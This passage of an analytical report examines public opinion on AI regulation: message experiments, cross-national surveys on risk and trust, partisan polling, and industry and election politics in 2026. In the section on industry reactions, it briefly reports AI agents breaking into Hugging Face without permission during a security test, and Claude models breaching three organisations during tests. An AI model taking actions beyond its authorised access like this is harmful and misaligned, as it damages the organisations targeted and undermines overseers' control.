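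The speeches also had different effects on whether people wanted politicians to intervene and on which policies they supported. Participants could select any of nine policies, and all three speeches slightly raised support for a category that combined stronger regulation of AI and social media with breaking up large technology companies. The optimistic speech did so even though it made people less likely to want intervention at all. The pessimistic speech sharply increased worry about jobs but raised support for this category little more than the other speeches did. This is a problem for campaigners who hope to turn worry about jobs into support for safety rules.

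### From willingness to signatures

Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicising AI reduces people's willingness to mobilise. The optimistic and balanced speeches did reduce it, but the pessimistic speech had no significant effect. When the results are split by country, the falls were significant only in the United States, at about 5 points for each speech. Most people who reacted this way had no settled opinion about AI and work. Hearing a politician say that the effects were good or uncertain may have left them less sure that they had a reason to sign.

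The design allows a more mundane explanation. Everyone who read a speech had to answer questions about it correctly before continuing, while the control group had no such task. If the extra work made people less patient with petitions, it would have lowered willingness to sign in all three speech groups, and the pessimistic speech must then have raised it again. Comparing the speeches with each other avoids this problem because all their readers did the same task. Readers of the pessimistic speech were 3.8 points more willing to sign than readers of the optimistic one, a difference larger than the margin of error. For a campaign choosing between speeches, this comparison is also more useful than the one with the control group.

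About 43% of the whole sample said they would sign a petition, but only about 320 people, or 3%, actually signed on Change.org. The polling company had insisted on putting the link at the end of the survey, which probably reduced the number of signatures. Over half of those who signed chose the balanced petition, and only 12% chose the optimistic one. The researchers couldn't match signatures to speeches, so their experiment shows effects on willingness to sign but not on actual signing.

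Social Change Lab found a much higher signing rate, with over a quarter of its participants signing a real petition for AI regulation. The gap between 3% and 25% may reflect the country, the date or the petition, but it probably also depends on how easy each survey made it to sign. Signing an online petition takes less commitment than attending a hearing, and a legislator who has seen thousands of petitions may notice only the people who attend.

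Some groups may be easier to mobilise than others. Among people over 65, the pessimistic speech raised willingness to sign by 6.7 points. Support for the pessimistic petition rose by 7.7 points, while support for the other two hardly changed. Battiston and colleagues examined twelve subgroups, enough that a few large effects will appear by chance. But Trippenbach and colleagues found that Americans aged 65 and over responded most strongly to messages about jobs and children, which makes the result a little more believable.

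### Competing messages and lasting effects

People seldom hear only from a rule's advocates. The balanced speech, which comes closest in these experiments to hearing both sides, raised the demand for intervention by 4.0 points. If the effects of its hopeful and gloomy parts had averaged out, the increase would have been about 2 points. The gloomy part may therefore have had more influence, although a difference of that size could be due to chance.

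Engagious also tested an opposing script that promised benefits for health, food and growth. Respondents didn't believe many of the promises, and they weren't persuaded that AI would solve its own energy problem or serve as a patient tutor for children. This is less encouraging for advocates than it sounds, because the firm itself describes the script's arguments as weak, and a real opponent would pick stronger ones. Without prompting, some conservative men raised a stronger argument, that American rules wouldn't bind China. Most of these men favoured a binding international agreement.

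The September 2024 poll on SB 1047 shows better than the message experiments how a contested campaign affects opinion. Supporters' lead shrank by more than half once respondents had read more arguments and the names of the people on each side. None of the message experiments attached a real party leader to a rule, and a familiar name might well change opinion more than whether a message stresses jobs or extinction.

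Any effect of these messages may not last. Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of their participants again about two months later and found no remaining difference between the groups in their demand for intervention. With around 750 people in each group, however, the margin of error rose to nearly 5 points, so an effect that had shrunk from 6.7 points to 3 would probably have gone undetected. The follow-up also came after Trump's election and the collapse of the German government, which gave people other things to think about.

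The researchers suggest that a message's effect fades faster when it only brings a subject to mind than when it teaches people something new. If so, the account of the Hugging Face attack might have a longer-lasting effect than a politician's general warning, because most listeners were hearing about the attack for the first time. Nobody has yet followed up with those focus groups to test this.

### Whether any message provoked reactance

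Reactance should produce a backlash, in which people who feel pushed become angry and move away from the message. No experiment here clearly shows this. In the three-country study, people mostly moved towards the view in the speech they read, even when it contradicted their existing views. The optimistic speech lowered demand for intervention among people who were initially pessimistic, and the pessimistic speech raised worry about jobs mainly among those who were initially optimistic.

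Resistance to a politician's pressure probably doesn't explain the fall in willingness to sign, because the pessimistic speech was just as political and should have caused it too. The researchers asked about anger only in the follow-up survey about two months later, when participants associated the balanced petition with less anger than the other two. Those answers don't show how angry the speeches made people when they first read them. The reaction of conservatives who disliked "more regulation" but accepted particular measures looks more like resistance to pressure, though distrust of bureaucrats explains it at least as well.

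These studies were also unlikely to find reactance among the people most likely to feel it. An engineer who wants to release her own model or a founder who expects to grow might lose some freedom when companies have to report incidents, but a retired teacher does not. A test on engineers could vary only the remedy, with some reading about voluntary testing and others about a requirement to get permission before release. If the second group became angrier and also began to doubt the danger, that would strengthen the case for both reactance and solution aversion as explanations of industry opposition.

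### Andrew Ng's charge of propaganda

Andrew Ng, who had earlier attacked licences for AI work, calls this kind of testing propaganda. The charge is most serious when advocates campaign on a different concern from the one that motivates them. For example, an advocate who mainly fears extinction might start talking about data centres instead because a survey showed that warnings about extinction don't persuade people. She would be choosing her argument for its effect, and her listeners might think they were joining a campaign about electricity bills.

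Trippenbach and colleagues give this objection some support. They want campaigners to win public backing by focusing on present harms, then use that backing to push for rules that also cover catastrophe. They explain that people overestimate how common something is when examples come easily to mind, and recommend vivid stories of present harm "regardless of how common they may be". A campaign that followed this advice could leave parents with an exaggerated idea of how often chatbots contribute to suicides, even if every story was true.

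Advocates can reply that testing a message doesn't make it false. Companies, charities and political parties all test theirs, and a doctor who learns which explanation persuades patients to take their medicine isn't deceiving them. People really do lose jobs, and some children have been harmed. Independent audits, testing before release and liability could reduce both present and catastrophic harms, so someone who supports them because of present harms isn't necessarily being tricked into helping prevent catastrophic ones. The team also published its strategy, which propagandists seldom do.

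This reply works better for some campaigns than for others. The sequence that Engagious tested states the catastrophic risk openly, after the present problems and before the remedies, so listeners know what the rules are for. A campaign that talked about job losses instead of extinction and then asked for a law on biological weapons would be harder to defend. It might also fail to win support, since workers worried about redundancy gain nothing from a law like the Illinois act and may notice.

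An experiment could also test how much Ng's objection matters in practice. Robison weakened party cues by telling voters that lobbyists were behind their party's position. A researcher could similarly tell some participants that the sender of a message about AI worries mainly about extinction and chose to talk about jobs because that topic tested well. If support for the rule stayed about the same, the charge of propaganda would matter less. If support fell sharply, advocates would have good reason to say what worries them from the start, even if that made a weaker first impression.

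## Perceived risk, trust and party in the surveys of 2025 and 2026

Most voters will never read a message that campaigners have tested, so their opinion of an AI law will depend on what they already believe about AI and whom they trust to deal with it. In surveys from several countries, people who think AI is risky are more likely to want rules. The results on trust conflict, partly because researchers have used the word to mean several different things. One American polling organisation found no difference between Republicans and Democrats on one question in 2025 and an 18-point difference on another. The two questions were asked three months apart.

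### Choosing between proposals in seven countries

In a conjoint experiment, people choose between packages whose features vary at random, and researchers work out from thousands of choices how much each feature affected them. Lundgren and Tallberg showed each respondent nine pairs of proposals, three each on AI at work, in policing and in warfare. The proposals varied in aim (safety or innovation), author (government or technology firms) and level (national or international).

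Their main measure is how often people chose a proposal that had a given feature. Since everyone had to pick one proposal from each pair, the average must be 50%. The 12-point gap between safety and innovation therefore means that safety proposals won about 56% of the time and innovation proposals about 44%. But in roughly 43% of the pairs both proposals had the same aim, so nobody could express a preference about it. Those pairs average 50% by construction. If p is how often people chose safety in the other 57%, then:

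0.43 × 50% + 0.57 × p = 56%, so p ≈ 60%

People chose safety in about three out of five pairs that offered both aims. By the same calculation, they preferred government proposals to company ones by only about 53% to 47%.

The experiment varied the proposals' features at random, so it shows that a rule's aim affected people's choices, which an ordinary survey couldn't show. But the proposals gave very little detail, and none mentioned a cost, a delay or a politician.

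Respondents also rated every proposal from 1 to 7, and even proposals with the less popular features averaged above the midpoint. Someone who "supports AI regulation" may therefore be content with rules that technology firms write or rules meant to speed up innovation, neither of which would satisfy the sponsors of SB 1047.

### Who wanted AI regulated

Before the experiment, the same respondents had rated how strongly they agreed that AI requires regulation, on a seven-point scale. Lundgren and Tallberg looked at which characteristics went with stronger agreement, an analysis they hadn't planned in advance.

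People who saw AI as more of a risk than an opportunity scored 0.63 points higher on support than those who saw more opportunity, after controlling for country, age, education and other differences. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues couldn't test this relationship with their 2021 model. Respondents who placed themselves exactly between risk and opportunity were the least supportive, 0.21 points below those who saw more opportunity, so support did not rise steadily with perceived risk.

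The question's wording may explain this oddity. The scale ran from "always an opportunity" to "always a risk", so a person who thinks AI could cure cancer and also kill everyone would have to answer near the middle, as would a person who has never thought about it. The low support in the middle suggests that indifferent people outnumbered conflicted ones, and that some of the apparent effect of fear is an effect of paying attention.

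Respondents who answered three factual questions about AI correctly also scored 0.26 points higher on support for regulation. The questions asked them to pick out a use of AI, recognise Anthropic as an AI company and identify deepfakes as something people fear from AI. People who got all three right had probably been following the news, including news about harm from AI. As with nanotechnology, the correlation doesn't show that teaching people about AI would change their minds.

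Older, richer and better educated respondents were also more supportive, with a gap of about 0.6 points between the top and bottom groups on each measure. Occupation made no detectable difference. This is weak evidence against material interest as an explanation, since one might expect workers who fear replacement to want more rules. But the categories were broad, such as "manual" and "professional or managerial", and could combine people with very different prospects, such as translators and surgeons.

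Neither ideology nor trust in government clearly predicted support. Both results need some care.

"Ideology" here means the average of answers to three questions on income equality, public ownership and the government's responsibility for people, so it measures economic left and right rather than party. Lundgren and Tallberg predicted that left-leaning respondents would more strongly prefer government authority to company authority, but found only limited support.

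People with high trust in government scored 0.12 points higher than people with low trust. Given the study's margin of error, the true difference could be anywhere from slightly below zero to 0.28 points, so a small effect remains possible. When respondents had to choose who would write the rules, those who trusted their government were more likely to pick government proposals, while those who trusted technology companies leaned less towards government but still slightly preferred it. Across the seven countries, support for rules was more closely tied to perceived risk than to trust, which mattered more for who people wanted to write them.

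### The gap between elites and other people

Lundgren and Tallberg also compared 1,632 "elite" respondents, who had high education, high income and a professional or managerial job, with 6,446 who had none of these. Among the elites, safety proposals gained about 8.5 percentage points less and government authority gained 8.6 points more.

The second difference does not fit easily with a simple account in which people with status resist regulators because they have power to lose. These elites favored having the state write the rules more strongly than others did. They also placed less value on the kind of caution an AI founder would probably call excessive, so they resemble the industry's critics on state regulation and its supporters on caution.

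Both numbers warrant caution because the comparison pools seven countries with very different proportions of high earners. By the study's income brackets, 48% of Indian respondents and 35% of Chinese respondents had high incomes, compared with about 13% in the United States, Britain and Germany. India and China also had the weakest preference for safety, and China had the strongest preference for government, so part of the gap between elites and others may reflect differences between countries.

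The group is also very different from the people AI rules would apply to. The definition of elite used here includes a hospital manager in Delhi but might exclude a founder living on a small salary.

### Support for slowing or banning AI

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, by Justin Bullock and colleagues, found a stronger role for trust. It analysed a survey of 1,099 American adults from May to July 2023, around the time of the extinction statement. Perceived risk was the average of four answers: whether AI was likely to cause human extinction, and whether it might harm the respondent, other Americans and future generations. Respondents also answered three questions about slowing AI development and three about bans, such as a ban on developing AI smarter than humans.

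The table shows how each factor related to support, holding the other factors and people's backgrounds constant. The unit is the standard deviation, a measure of how much people's answers typically vary.

| Factor, one standard deviation higher | Support for slowing AI | Support for bans |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | +0.49 | +0.59 |
| Trust in government | +0.16 | +0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.14 | No significant difference |
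| Trust in AI systems | −0.18 | −0.16 |

Perceived risk had a standard deviation of 1.62 points on a seven-point scale. A person who perceived that much more risk than someone otherwise similar would score about 0.76 points higher on support for slowing AI (0.49 × 1.56) and 0.96 points higher on support for bans (0.59 × 1.63). Background and trust together accounted for 28% of the variation in support for slowing AI and 20% of the variation in support for bans. Adding perceived risk raised both figures to 46%.

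The link between perceived risk and support for restricting AI is probably real, but the questionnaire may have inflated it. Some people tend to agree with whatever statement they read. Agreeing with any of the four statements about risk counted as perceiving more risk, and agreeing with any of the three about bans counted as more support. People who tend to agree would therefore score high on both, even if they saw no connection between danger and policy. One of the three statements about slowing AI was worded the opposite way, which limits this problem, and perceived risk was less strongly related to support for slowing AI than to support for bans.

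The result for trust in government is fragile. In the raw data, people who scored high on the researchers' measure of it were no more likely to support slowing or banning AI. The positive relationship appears only after controlling for trust in AI companies and AI systems. Americans who trusted the government to handle AI also tended to trust the companies. People who trust both have little reason to want AI slowed down, and the strongest supporters of rules should be those who trust the government but not the companies.

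Two of the three questions in the measure also concerned the government's power to regulate AI, which has more to do with competence than with good faith. When Bullock and colleagues used only the question about trust, the relationship shrank to 0.08 for both policies. This partly reconciles their study with the seven-country one, in which trust in government didn't clearly matter.

Trust in companies predicted less support for bans, but the relationship disappeared once Bullock and colleagues took perceived risk into account. People who trust the companies may oppose bans because they think the companies will keep AI safe. Or people who already think AI is safe may see no reason to distrust its makers. A single survey can't distinguish between these explanations, and Bullock and colleagues say theirs couldn't test causes.

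### Fear of losing control in Germany

*Understanding support for AI regulation*, by Andrea Cremaschi, Dae-Jin Lee and Manuele Leonelli, uses June 2023 telephone interviews with 1,506 people in Germany, commissioned by the German government's press office. About 90% wanted legal requirements for AI, which left little room for fear to increase support.

The three researchers fitted a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each opinion is a point and an arrow between two points means that the probabilities of one opinion depend on the other. Software tried many diagrams and kept the arrows that fitted the data well. In the resulting diagram, one arrow runs from fear that AI will become uncontrollable to opinion of the European Union's planned rules, and another runs from that opinion to support for legal requirements. The arrows describe how opinions went together and don't establish causes.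 The researchers also ruled out some arrows in advance, such as any from opinions about AI to how a person votes.

| View of the EU's rules | Among those who strongly feared losing control | Among those who strongly rejected that fear | Share with this view who wanted legal requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not strict enough | 48% | 17% | 93% |
| Appropriate | 35% | 55% | 92% |
| Too strict | 9% | 20% | 73% |
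| Don't know | 8% | 9% | 88% |

Multiplying along each row and adding the results gives support among the fearful of 0.48 × 93% + 0.35 × 92% + 0.09 × 73% + 0.08 × 88%, or about 91%. The same calculation gives about 88% for those without the fear. Fear therefore went with a large difference in how strict people wanted the rules to be but hardly any difference in whether they wanted rules at all, so a yes-or-no question about regulation would have missed most of the difference between the two groups.

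Even the answers about strictness may be vaguer than they seem. About 77% of these Germans had not heard of the EU's regulation, yet only 8% said they didn't know whether it was appropriate. Many were presumably reporting a general feeling about AI or the EU.

Support for legal requirements varied a little with voting intention. It was 94% among left-wing voters, 88% among right-wing voters, and lowest, at 84%, in a mixed group that included non-voters. Support was also lower among people who hadn't recently come across AI in the media (82%, compared with 92% of those who had). Like the undecided respondents in the seven-country survey, the people least interested in rules seem to have had the least interest in AI.

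Voting intention was directly linked to support for rules among respondents who saw AI at least partly as a risk, but not among those who saw it at least partly as an opportunity. Cremaschi and colleagues interpret this as two ways of forming an opinion, one more political and the other based on the policy itself. That is possible, but when nine out of ten people agree, there are very few dissenters to study to learn why people disagree.

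### What commentators on AI risk disagree about

An ordinary voter can't check whether advanced AI will escape human control, so her view depends largely on whom she believes, and authorities on the subject contradict each other. If they disagreed mostly about values, she could side with those who shared hers, but a disagreement mostly about what will happen would require her to judge their competence or honesty.

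In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the source of disagreement about AI by analyzing 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, which features interviews with scientists, executives and writers. They used language models to break each guest's argument about AI into premises, which could be current facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions or values. The models then paired optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones and marked where they were incompatible. A disagreement counted as a root if settling another one wouldn't have resolved it.

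The guests drew 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk. The table shows where their arguments diverged and where they would have diverged if every kind of premise were equally contentious.

| Kind of premise | Share of root disagreements | Expected share |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 40% | 29% |
| Forecast | 26% | 11% |
| Current fact | 19% | 39% |
| Value | 11% | 17% |

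The AI researcher Yann LeCun, an optimist, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both regard human extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and thinks many good AI systems would restrain a bad one. Yampolskiy expects AI systems to modify themselves and thinks a single failure could be final.

Guests may leave their values unsaid. Koçak and colleagues tried to allow for this by having the models fill in unstated premises, and over 40% of the value premises they recorded were unstated. Values also came up more often in arguments about AI companions, where guests disagreed about what counts as a real relationship, although that part of the sample was too small to be sure of the difference. The method therefore seems able to detect a conflict of values when there is one. Koçak and colleagues also cite an earlier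 project in which opposing experts argued for months, which likewise traced the dispute mainly to forecasts and causes.

This supports the view that well-informed people sincerely disagree about the risk, at least among the guests of one podcast. But Koçak and colleagues studied the reasons people gave in public and make no claim about why they gave them. If solution aversion affects experts, it could lead them to sincerely forecast that AI will improve gradually, and forecasts are the hardest premises for others to check.

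None of the studies discussed here measures how threatened AI developers or founders feel by regulators. Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed elites from every industry, and consider the gap they report consistent with a 2025 comparison of AI experts and the American public by the Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation. Neither the elites nor the AI experts are the same group as the people a rule would bind. Broockman and colleagues surveyed founders, but before frontier models existed and mainly about labour rules. Researchers still need to ask engineers whether a regulator would take away their control over their work, or whether the regulator's supporters look down on them, and then ask what they think of a particular bill.

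Public trust in experts is no better documented in this context. Many Americans had confidence in university researchers in 2018, but warnings from company heads did not move the conservatives Engagious studied. "Experts" may be too broad a category to be useful, since a voter can trust a professor and distrust an executive who makes the same prediction.

### Whether the parties have split

In 2023, the share of people who felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI was about 13 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats. That lead had disappeared by 2025, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025). The share among Democrats rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023 and 51% in June 2025, while the share among Republicans fell by 9 points between 2023 and 2025, to 50%.

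Other surveys show a wide partisan gap. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans thought the government had done too little about AI. A September 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC found that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was moving too fast. Yet the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, the think tank that polled Californians on SB 1047, has reported nearly equal results for the two parties.

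| Question | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI (Pew Research Center, June 2025) | 51% | 50% | 1 point |
| Trust the US to regulate AI effectively (Pew Research Center, March 2025) | 36% | 54% | 18 points |
| Government has done too little (Annenberg) | 77% | 53% | 24 points |
| AI is moving too fast (AP-NORC, September 2026) | 76% | 54% | 22 points |

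Much of this variation must come from the questions. Pew asked the first two within three months of each other, using members of the same panel, and found no party difference on the first and a large one on the second, so a sponsor's bias can't explain the contrast. The first question is about AI and the second is about the country's ability to govern it, which in 2025 meant under Donald Trump.

The Annenberg question, which asks whether the government has done too little, mixes views on AI policy with views of the president. Suppose two voters have the same view of AI and want the same law, but only one approves of the president. The one who disapproves can readily say the government has done too little, while the other has to criticise her own side to say so. That makes it more striking that 53% of Republicans said it.

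The AP-NORC result is harder to explain away because the question doesn't mention the government. It may show that the parties have moved apart since June 2025. Pew's figures had been heading in that direction, and if the trend had continued, Democrats would have been well ahead of Republicans in concern about AI by the autumn of 2026. But people can be concerned about AI without thinking it is moving too fast. A Republican who is also worried about China, for example, may accept the speed. Only repeating one of these questions in the same words could show whether opinion has changed or the difference comes from the wording.

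Sponsors influence survey results mostly through the questions they choose. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which favours regulation, first asked about SB 1047 by describing the same danger and the same remedy to Democrats and Republicans, without mentioning a president. Such a question is a reasonable way to find out what people think of a remedy, but it is a poor guide to how they will respond once the president attacks it. A sponsor that wants to show agreement has a reason to leave the president out, while a campaign that wants to rally one party has a reason to mention him.

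Even the widest of these gaps is a difference of degree, since more than half of Republicans also thought that AI was moving too fast and that the government had done too little. Most members of both parties lean the same way, so the issue is not yet polarised like abortion or gun control, though they could still disagree over a particular bill. The gap on the Annenberg question is also no larger than the gaps of about 30 points on government regulation of AI that Jacobson's survey of state legislators and the first survey of local officials had found by 2022. Politicians and voters aren't directly comparable, but these older figures are a reason not to describe the divide as new.

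In the 2023 survey that Bullock and colleagues used, by contrast, conservatives were slightly more likely than liberals to support bans on advanced AI, and ideology made no difference to support for slowing it down. The difference on bans faded once the researchers accounted for perceived risk.

### Trust that changes with the president

Partisanship is clearest in people's confidence in the regulator. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively rose from 54% in 2024, when Joe Biden was president, to 74% in February 2026, under Trump. Among Republicans, the share fell from 70% to 61%. In both parties, low confidence was more common when the other party held the presidency.

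| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI | Own party's president | Other party's president |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 54% | 74% |
| Republicans | 61% | 70% |

People had more confidence when their own party was in charge. Group loyalty could explain this, but so could people's views of each administration's policies. Two months before the second survey, Trump had signed an order to challenge state AI laws. A Democrat who wanted those laws could have lost confidence in the federal government for that reason alone, and a Republican who thought they went too far could have gained some.

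Whatever explains the swing, distrust is common in both parties. Most Democrats under Biden and most Republicans under Trump lacked confidence in the government's ability. When the president changed, the share lacking confidence moved by 9 points in one party and 20 in the other, but it stayed above half in both.

Confidence in AI companies has begun to divide the parties as well. In 2024, 59% of Democrats and 60% of Republicans had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. By 2026, the figures were 65% for Democrats and 53% for Republicans. This change is harder to explain as a verdict on who was in office, because elections don't change who runs the companies. Perhaps voters had come to see the industry as an ally of the administration after the White House spent a year fighting state rules on the industry's behalf, but Pew Research Center didn't ask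 about that.

Wording affects these answers too. In March 2025, a survey asked whether people trusted "the US", the European Union and China to regulate AI, and 38% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats said they had little or no trust in the US. Eleven months later, when the question was about confidence in the US government, the shares were 61% and 74%. Both were about 20 points higher, probably in part because a comparison with China brings out some patriotism that a question about the government doesn't. Opinion may also have soured between the surveys. The earlier survey also shows that Democrats' distrust was directed at US regulators rather than regulators in general, since 54% of Democrats trusted the EU to regulate AI and 36% trusted the US. Only about a third of Republicans trusted the EU.

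Democrats' confidence in government fell, but the Annenberg and AP-NORC figures show no sign that their support for AI rules fell with it. This suggests that trust in government isn't what makes people want AI rules. People can lack confidence because they expect the government to regulate too much or too little. A Republican in 2024 might have expected Biden's officials to regulate AI too heavily, while a Democrat in 2026 might expect Trump's officials not to regulate it at all. Pew would count both as distrustful, but the Republican has a reason to oppose a federal AI law, while the Democrat has a reason to want a strict one that leaves officials little discretion, or to want her state to pass its own.

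## Industry and voters in 2026

People risk nothing by answering a survey, but companies and politicians can lose money or office by taking a position on AI rules. Many of them had to take one in 2026. AI systems attacked real organisations over the summer, technology investors and safety advocates spent more than $100 million on election campaigns, and Americans voted in November.

### What AI companies asked for after the summer

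In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a security test broke into Hugging Face without permission, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

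More than 1,100 employees of AI companies then signed a letter asking for tools to pace AI development. On 9 September, OpenAI called for mandatory national rules, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). Three days later Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating how fast the industry advances, and cooperating with other countries. Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself. Elon Musk, who had endorsed David Sacks's attack on Anthropic eleven months earlier, posted "Dario is right".

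These positions were less of a reversal than they seem. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 partly because it wanted the federal government to regulate AI instead, and in June 2026 the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) still described it as wanting only federal regulation. Anthropic already supported stricter laws in California and New York. OpenAI's emphasis on binding rules and Amodei's call for a slower pace were new in September.

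### Evidence, reputation or advantage

The incidents are the most obvious explanation. OpenAI also paused some training of its latest models for two weeks in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). A pause is a greater sacrifice than a statement, so it is better evidence that the company took the danger seriously.

The employees' letter is similar evidence, because people who work for AI companies, and often own shares in them, may lose money if development slows. About ten times as many people signed it as signed the 2024 employees' letter supporting SB 1047. But the industry had grown since then, and asking for tools to pace development doesn't commit anyone to using them.

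Mark Zuckerberg reacted differently to the same summer's events. He said Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, but implied that the whole industry didn't need to slow down, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). A company can evidently accept that a model is risky and still think each developer should decide for itself when to wait.

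OpenAI's concern for its reputation is hard to separate from its response to the evidence, because its own agents had carried out the attack. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the breach in the same week that OpenAI called for national rules. The company also had to consider its staff. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, withdrew a planned $25 million donation to Leading the Future after many employees objected to the super PAC's campaign against a New York candidate. Leading the Future was founded in 2025 to oppose state AI laws. Pressure from colleagues changed what Brockman did with his money, though it may not have changed his opinion of AI rules.

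Trust in the messenger seems a weaker explanation for the executives' behaviour. Amodei ran a competing company, so Altman and Musk had little reason to adopt a view just because he held it. The 1,100 employees may have been more persuasive, since they were colleagues who understood the technology, but the companies also couldn't easily replace them.

Rivals could make the same request for commercial advantage. Suppose two companies would each gain 3 if both slowed down and 2 if both raced. If only one raced, it would gain 4 and the other nothing. Each company does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and gain 2. A rule that made both slow down would give each of them 3. A company would want such a rule whether it feared a catastrophe or only falling behind. The Los Angeles Times reported in June that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. Investors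 may prefer predictable rules to another accident.

But the companies' commercial interests were much the same in June as in September, so they explain the kind of rule each company preferred better than they explain the timing. The incidents and the scrutiny that followed fit the timing better.

### Rules that large companies can afford

Critics suspect large companies of regulatory capture because a fixed compliance cost takes a larger share of a small competitor's revenue. A $2 million audit would take 0.01% of the revenue of a company earning $20 billion a year, but 25% of the $8 million that the Chicago founder's company earns. If the law applied to both, the large company might gain more from losing a competitor than it spent on the audit.

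The charge doesn't fit the Illinois act, which both OpenAI and Anthropic backed, because the act exempts the founder's small company. The charge would apply better to a national law without such an exemption, and a call for "mandatory rules" leaves open whether small companies would be exempt.

OpenAI and Anthropic also both backed California laws on AI in 2026. OpenAI's support is more informative, because it shows the company would accept something other than the federal-only regulation it wanted. Perhaps it had concluded that Congress wouldn't act soon, and that it could influence a state law more by supporting it than by fighting it. That would be a commercial reason, but a different one from wanting to crush start-ups.

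### The White House accord

President Trump wanted no new rules, and by mid-September he had said that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president (Axios, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs*, 2026). On 29 September he and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but no court can enforce these promises.

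Companies that had disagreed about slowing down two weeks earlier all signed the accord, so their signatures are weak evidence of their views on binding rules. In the accord, they promise an outside audit, which Illinois will require from 2028. If a company accepts the voluntary audit but fights the Illinois requirement, it may object to being compelled, as reactance theory would predict. It may also have found that an auditor it appoints under a voluntary accord is easier to satisfy.

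The administration used "super intelligence" in other names too. In September, it announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, which China called the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement. In October, Trump chose Jay Clayton to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", as Gizmodo reported in *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New ‘Super Intelligence’ Czar* (2026). Safety researchers had long used the term for AI that far surpasses people, usually as a warning. In the name of a government programme, it might make that danger seem more real, or make such AI sound like a prize for the country to win. An experiment that varied only the name could show which effect is stronger.

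### Two networks of super PACs

According to campaign filings cited in Truthdig's *Data Center Group Spent Millions to Influence Ohio Election* (2026), Leading the Future had raised about $125.8 million by 29 October. Almost all came from five sources: $25 million each from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $50 million from their firm, Andreessen Horowitz, and $12.5 million each from Brockman and his wife Anna.

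Its main rival, Public First, supported stricter rules and opposed preemption of state laws. Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, founded it. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) reported that the network's non-profit arm had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. According to an Intercept investigation summarised by HR NEWS (2026), Anthropic gave its money on the condition that the group didn't spend it on elections, while Amodei gave $1 million of his own. Even so, the money could pay for the group's other work and leave more of its remaining funds for campaigns. Some of the network's donors are anonymous, which makes it hard to say whose interests it served.

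| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending in the midterms | At least $54 million | Over $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates backed for Congress | 48 | 17 |
| Candidates who won | 41, with two races undecided | 10 |

These are NDTV Profit's figures from just after the election. The amounts depend on what each group counts, and federal records of direct spending on candidates show much less.

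Many of Leading the Future's candidates were running in safe seats, so its success rate of 85%, compared with Public First's 59%, doesn't show that its spending was more effective. A group that backed 40 candidates who each already had a 95% chance of winning would expect 38 victories even if its advertisements had no effect. A fair test would compare each result with what forecasters expected before the group spent money on the race.

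Many of the advertisements didn't mention AI. In February, the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) described the strategy as talking about whatever voters already cared about, such as the economy or immigration. The rival network's advertisements could be just as generic. Such advertisements contained no argument about AI, so viewers' votes can't show whether they accepted one.

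Leading the Future had a reason to avoid the subject. In a poll of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio, about three-quarters of respondents, and about three in five Republicans, said that funding from AI super PACs would make them less likely to support a candidate. Common Dreams (2026) reports that one of the poll's two sponsors was Guardrails Action, which campaigns for strong AI rules. Voters' predictions about their own reactions are unreliable, but Robison's experiments on lobbying give some reason to think that news of the funding would make a candidate less appealing.

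Donations didn't reliably buy agreement either. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida, but he publicly supported state AI rules that the group's donors opposed. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of its main beneficiaries, wanted "federal guardrails". The money may still have made politicians more willing to listen to the donors, which is useful to a group that mainly wants to stop or weaken a bill.

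### The race in New York's 12th district

Alex Bores was the lead sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, which requires developers of frontier models to disclose safety information. He ran for Congress in a Democratic primary in Manhattan, and Leading the Future made him its first target. He lost the 23 June primary to Micah Lasher, another state legislator, according to a projection in CBS News' *Assemblyman Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic House primary in NY-12* (2026). With most votes counted, Lasher had 39% and Bores 35%.

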